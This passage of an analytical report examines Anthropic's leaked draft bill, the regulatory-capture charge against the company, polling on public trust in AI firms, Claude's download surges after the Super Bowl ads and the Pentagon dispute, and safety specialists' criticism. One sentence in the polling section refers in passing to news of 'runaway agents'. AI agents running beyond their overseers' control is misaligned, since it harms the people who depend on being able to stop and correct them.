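Anthropic's experience in June probably explains much of the draft. The Commerce Department had taken away its best product with a letter that gave no details. Under the draft, officials would have had to show a court that the bypass created an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a few minor software flaws would hardly have been enough. Wanting protection from arbitrary orders is reasonable. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for now seeming more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against anyone.

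A court hearing would take time, which matters if a model is spreading or helping with an attack. Congress could instead let officials suspend a model for a few days and require them to justify the order quickly to a judge. That would protect companies from an unexplained shutdown and still let the government act immediately in an emergency.

Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented policies it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company then promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough". The advocates who forced this retreat were angry because they had taken Anthropic's safety claims seriously, and Meta rarely faces that kind of pressure.

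### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to serve one's own company and burden its competitors. The charge would be true only if safety laws cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic and Anthropic benefited overall.

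Compliance costs small companies more in proportion to their size. If the frameworks, reports and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. This would give the largest companies a serious advantage if the laws covered every AI company.

Frontier-safety laws mostly don't burden start-ups. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model has none of the duties of a frontier developer, and one that trains a very large model but has little revenue is exempt from California's most expensive duties. The compliance costs fall mainly on OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, which can all afford them. The revenue exemption also creates a gap in safety, because Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell, could train an extremely powerful model without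 having to publish a framework under SB 53.

Profit seems an unlikely motive for Anthropic's support of SB 53. The law gave it little advantage over its main rivals, which already had frameworks too. Supporting it also annoyed the White House, which could harm Anthropic much more than a reporting requirement could harm Google.

The charge that Anthropic's safety proposals serve its commercial interests is more plausible for open-weight models. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei wants would burden these cheap alternatives to Claude most, because a developer can't recall them after release. But being unable to recall a model is also a safety reason to test it first, so the commercial benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Lawmakers could reduce the suspicion by having someone other than Anthropic set the test.

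The leaked draft also fits part of the charge. It would have protected Anthropic from states and from the Commerce Department, but it would have given OpenAI, Google and Meta the same protection. It is therefore closer to an industry request for lenient rules than to one company's attempt to cripple its competitors. Leading the Future's donors want something similar from Congress, and they have asked for it without needing to warn about extinction.

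## Whether the public trusts either kind of company

Neither kind of company has won much public trust. Nearly three-quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, and only modestly more people trust OpenAI than distrust it. Anthropic's Claude gained many users in early 2026, after the company mocked advertising in chatbots and then refused the Pentagon's contract terms, but Anthropic's trust rating hardly changed. Later that year, some of its closest allies among AI safety specialists turned against it.

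### Four things people call trust

People who say they trust an AI company may mean that they have heard of it, like it, rely on its product, or think it would act against its own interest to protect other people. Only the last meaning concerns whether a developer would hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous.

Many people know a product better than the company behind it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey's *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters that March and found that 74% were familiar with OpenAI, 47% with Anthropic and 15% with xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up and added to the list, so few people were ticking names at random.

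Most people seem to prefer the AI tool they already use, since ChatGPT leads Claude by about five to one in both preference and use. YouGov's *US AI brand rankings report 2026* (2026) asked recent users of generative AI which tool they liked or preferred using most, and 33.7% chose ChatGPT while 6.1% chose Claude. In Verasight's survey, 45% of people who knew of any AI tool had used ChatGPT in the past month and 9% had used Claude.

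People can rely on a chatbot with little trust in the company that makes it. ChatGPT is free and easy to stop using, and users can often check its answers. Someone who asks it for a recipe risks a bad meal, and doesn't need to believe that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety. In the Verasight survey, 72% of people who knew of any AI tool had used one in the past month, but 55% of all adults did not trust such tools to give them accurate information.

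Use and trust have also moved in opposite directions. In *The AI Trust Report* (2026), Laughlin of the polling company Morning Consult reports that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it, fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April. ChatGPT's net trust was 18, about twice OpenAI's, so people seem to think better of the product than of the company. A larger share of people distrusted Meta AI than any other brand in the next table, but by September it was the second most used chatbot app in the United States, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly estimate of app use.

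### What Americans think of each developer

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing. It surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. The table uses answers from March and April 2026, and groups "a lot" with "some", and "not much" with "not at all".

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
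| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among people who have an opinion, Anthropic is trusted more than OpenAI, but both are trusted less than Google and Microsoft, neither of which is safety-first. Whether a company is safety-first or consumer-first therefore explains the ranking poorly. The public's decades of using search and office software may matter more.

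The people who know Anthropic are also unrepresentative of the public. Alvarez and colleagues found that recognition of its name was 26 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Morning Consult finds that graduates trust AI brands more than other people do, which helps Anthropic's score, but that Democrats trust them less than Republicans do, which hurts it. Whether or not these effects cancel out, the 65% can't be used to predict what everyone else would think if they learned more about the company.

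Anthropic is much further ahead in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of the most visible companies in America, where it came 15th and OpenAI came 68th (Axios, 2026). OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's partisan gap was one point. But people rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and the score also covers things like a company's business prospects (Axios, 2026). About 325 people rated each company between 13 February and 3 March, when Anthropic was getting unusually favourable attention.

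A survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 suggests the opposite. Generation Lab, a polling company, and CNBC asked them whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reports that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 31% Sam Altman, 30% Elon Musk and 29% Mark Zuckerberg. More than three in four did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The reported figures leave almost no room for a "don't know" answer. If people had to choose, many who had never heard of Amodei probably said they didn't trust him. Anthropic does better when pollsters ask only people who know the company than when they make everyone answer.

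Verasight came closest to asking about motives. When it asked about AI companies' proposals to regulate their own industry, 43% of respondents said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms, 9% said mainly to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% weren't sure. The question did not name Anthropic, but the result is bad for a company that presents its calls for regulation as proof of its good intentions.

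The same survey took place less than a week after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Yet when Morning Consult asked Americans who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the federal government had lower net trust (−28) than AI companies (−14). People may distrust both and still prefer that a company not judge its own product.

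### Trust in the industry, and support for rules

Polls about AI companies in general have far fewer undecided answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. Only 13% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and published the results. Just 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* (2026).

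Opinion of the technology itself is also fairly negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a more even split in October, with 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable, after unfavourable views had led by nine points the month before.

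Support for outside checks is much stronger than trust in the companies. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful models before release, and 81% supported letting the federal government block a dangerous one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording matters because people readily agree to safety rules when a question includes no drawback.

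These answers don't necessarily mean that the public shares Anthropic's priorities. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 20% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that there was a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation, while 39% agreed that people had used those products to spread misinformation. The results may differ partly because the Quinnipiac poll followed a summer of news about runaway agents, and partly because people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking the risk is real. Many people worry about catastrophe when a pollster brings it up, but it doesn't seem to be their main complaint about the companies.

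### Whether warnings help the company that gives them

A company's warning about its own product could raise trust because it seems to go against the company's interest, as when a car dealer points out a fault. It could also lower trust if listeners conclude that the product is dangerous or that the company is boasting about its power. Altman takes the second view of Amodei's warnings, and Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that he said doomerism hadn't helped.

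Poll trends can't show whether a company's warnings raise or lower public trust in it, because these companies differed in too many other ways. In the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic, which warns a great deal, and by 6 points for Google's Gemini, whose publicity is much milder. It fell by 2.2 points for OpenAI and 5.5 points for xAI.

A randomised experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would show some people a warning from a named developer, show others either the same warning from a university or an ordinary product announcement from that developer, and then ask everyone how much they trusted the developer. Hoes and Gilardi's online experiments randomised headlines about catastrophe, but they measured worry about AI's risks rather than trust in a developer.

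Verasight used a similar design to test whether the messenger affects support for a proposal. It asked people about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Half were told it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and the rest that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. With about 850 people in each group, a five-point gap could just about be chance. A similar test of a company's warning would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust in Anthropic from 17% to 22%.

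### The Super Bowl advertisements

Anthropic used its first Super Bowl advertisements, on 8 February 2026, to mock chatbots that put advertising in their answers. The advertisements focused on consumer harm and incentives and did not mention catastrophe. They also implied a sacrifice, since a company that refuses advertising gives up revenue.

*Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) gives download estimates from the app-data company Appfigures. Claude had about 63,000 downloads a day in mid-January, 116,000 after Anthropic began previewing its Super Bowl campaign online, and more than 170,000 on the day of the game. Downloads peaked at 225,000 on 17 February and were still above 200,000 three days later. In the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while downloads of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity fell.

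ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* uses Appfigures data and reports a much smaller rise of 32% in US downloads, from 37,400 a day to 49,200. That figure compares the three days from the game onwards with the three days before it, when the previews had already attracted attention, so it reflects the effect of game day and leaves out most of the campaign.

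The number of people using Claude rose less. The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users increased by 11% after the Super Bowl, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. ChatGPT probably still gained roughly seven to fifteen times as many users as Claude, since estimates from early 2026 put its mobile audience at 30 to 60 times Claude's.

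Anthropic also released a better model, Opus 4.6, at about the same time. Some people may have downloaded Claude for that reason, or because a Super Bowl advertisement made them curious. The campaign clearly worked as advertising, but nobody asked the new users whether they believed Anthropic would keep its promise if it needed the money.

### First place among iPhone apps

Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Claude had ranked 124th a month earlier. ChatGPT was back in first place on 9 March, according to *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (TBPN Digest, 2026).

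The number of people deleting ChatGPT rose 295% in a single day, to about four times the previous day's number, after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Those people could still be a very small share of ChatGPT's users. Lee's figures show that ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday but were only 2% below the level of a week earlier.

Claude also led only on iPhones, while ChatGPT remained first on Android, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*. Estimates in Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* put American downloads on 1 March at about 312,000 for ChatGPT and about 186,000 for Claude.

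Some of the new users may have been angrier with OpenAI than impressed by Anthropic. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that people on social media were calling for a boycott of ChatGPT. Anyone who joined the boycott needed another chatbot. But Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found in May that Anthropic's refusal drew praise from supporters of both parties.

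Apptopia argues that the dispute was not the main cause. Claude had been climbing since late January, which Apptopia attributes largely to a better product and promotional campaigns. The app's churn rate, the share of users who stop using it, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February. This explains how Claude came within reach of first place, but the news explains that weekend's jump in downloads much better than gradual improvement does. Battelle (2026), in *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?*, notes that on 2 March Anthropic gave free users a memory feature and a way to import their history from other chatbots. These came too late to put Claude in first place, though they may have helped to keep it there.

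Claude kept growing long after it lost its ranking. Apptopia estimates that Claude's share of daily American users of chatbot apps rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April and about 17% by June. Many of these people were adding Claude to the chatbots they already used, and Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT.

Public trust in Anthropic rose little, with a gain of 1.4 points in a Morning Consult comparison that ended in April, after both the advertisements and the Pentagon dispute. Even then, 73% of Americans had no opinion of the company, and most had not heard that it had refused a contract. An average can hide a strong reaction among the minority who followed the news, and the Axios Harris ranking suggests there was one.

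### Specialists turn against Anthropic

AI safety researchers can judge a developer on evidence that few app users see, such as its test reports and how it treats staff who object. Jacob Coxon had this kind of knowledge when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) appears to describe the same resignation, though it does not name the researcher, and quotes the researcher's warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". The accusation covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, which was supposed to be the most careful developer.

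Nolan writes that safety researchers and policy experts were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history. Before its share listing in November, some prominent ones broke with it publicly and began calling it a threat. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," said Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. The company replied that it remained true to its vision of AI centred on safety and people.

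A few interviews can't show how many specialists have changed their minds. Opinion also depends on the issue. In March, more than 30 people who worked in the industry filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026).

Anthropic's founders and later Jan Leike left OpenAI partly over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such terms and let him keep the shares. His refusal made his criticism more believable. The agreements also made the silence of other former employees weak evidence that they were satisfied.

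Leike and several other former OpenAI researchers went to Anthropic, so their departures partly showed confidence in the safety-first company. Coxon's departure didn't show confidence in any developer. A researcher who thinks all the frontier developers are reckless can't express that view by moving from one to another.

### Whether Anthropic faces a stricter standard

Specialists judge Anthropic more strictly than its rivals in some respects. Nathan Calvin's October list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, included a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Few people would list these as failings of Google or Meta. Amodei replied that they were ordinary business, and that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed them. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of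 Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism nearly every day.

Part of the extra strictness is reasonable. Anthropic uses its race-to-the-top argument to justify building a technology it considers dangerous. Meta makes no such argument, so evidence of ordinary commercial behaviour does less damage to its case. It is also fair to criticise a company for breaking a promise, even if its competitors never made the same one.

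Mowshowitz thinks people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they believe the safety problem is. Those who believe careful work by a well-run company is enough to solve it see Anthropic's mistakes as fixable and think it deserves support. Others believe the problem is so much harder that Anthropic can be better than every rival and still not be good enough. They would reject OpenAI by the same test, but they may spend more time arguing with Anthropic because it is more likely to listen, which can look like a double standard.

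The general public shows little sign of judging Anthropic this way. Digiday notes that the company dropped its promise to pause development the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude still went to the top of the iPhone chart, and probably few of its new users knew about the change. Specialists did know, and although there are few of them, Anthropic has reason to worry about their opinion because it recruits from among them.
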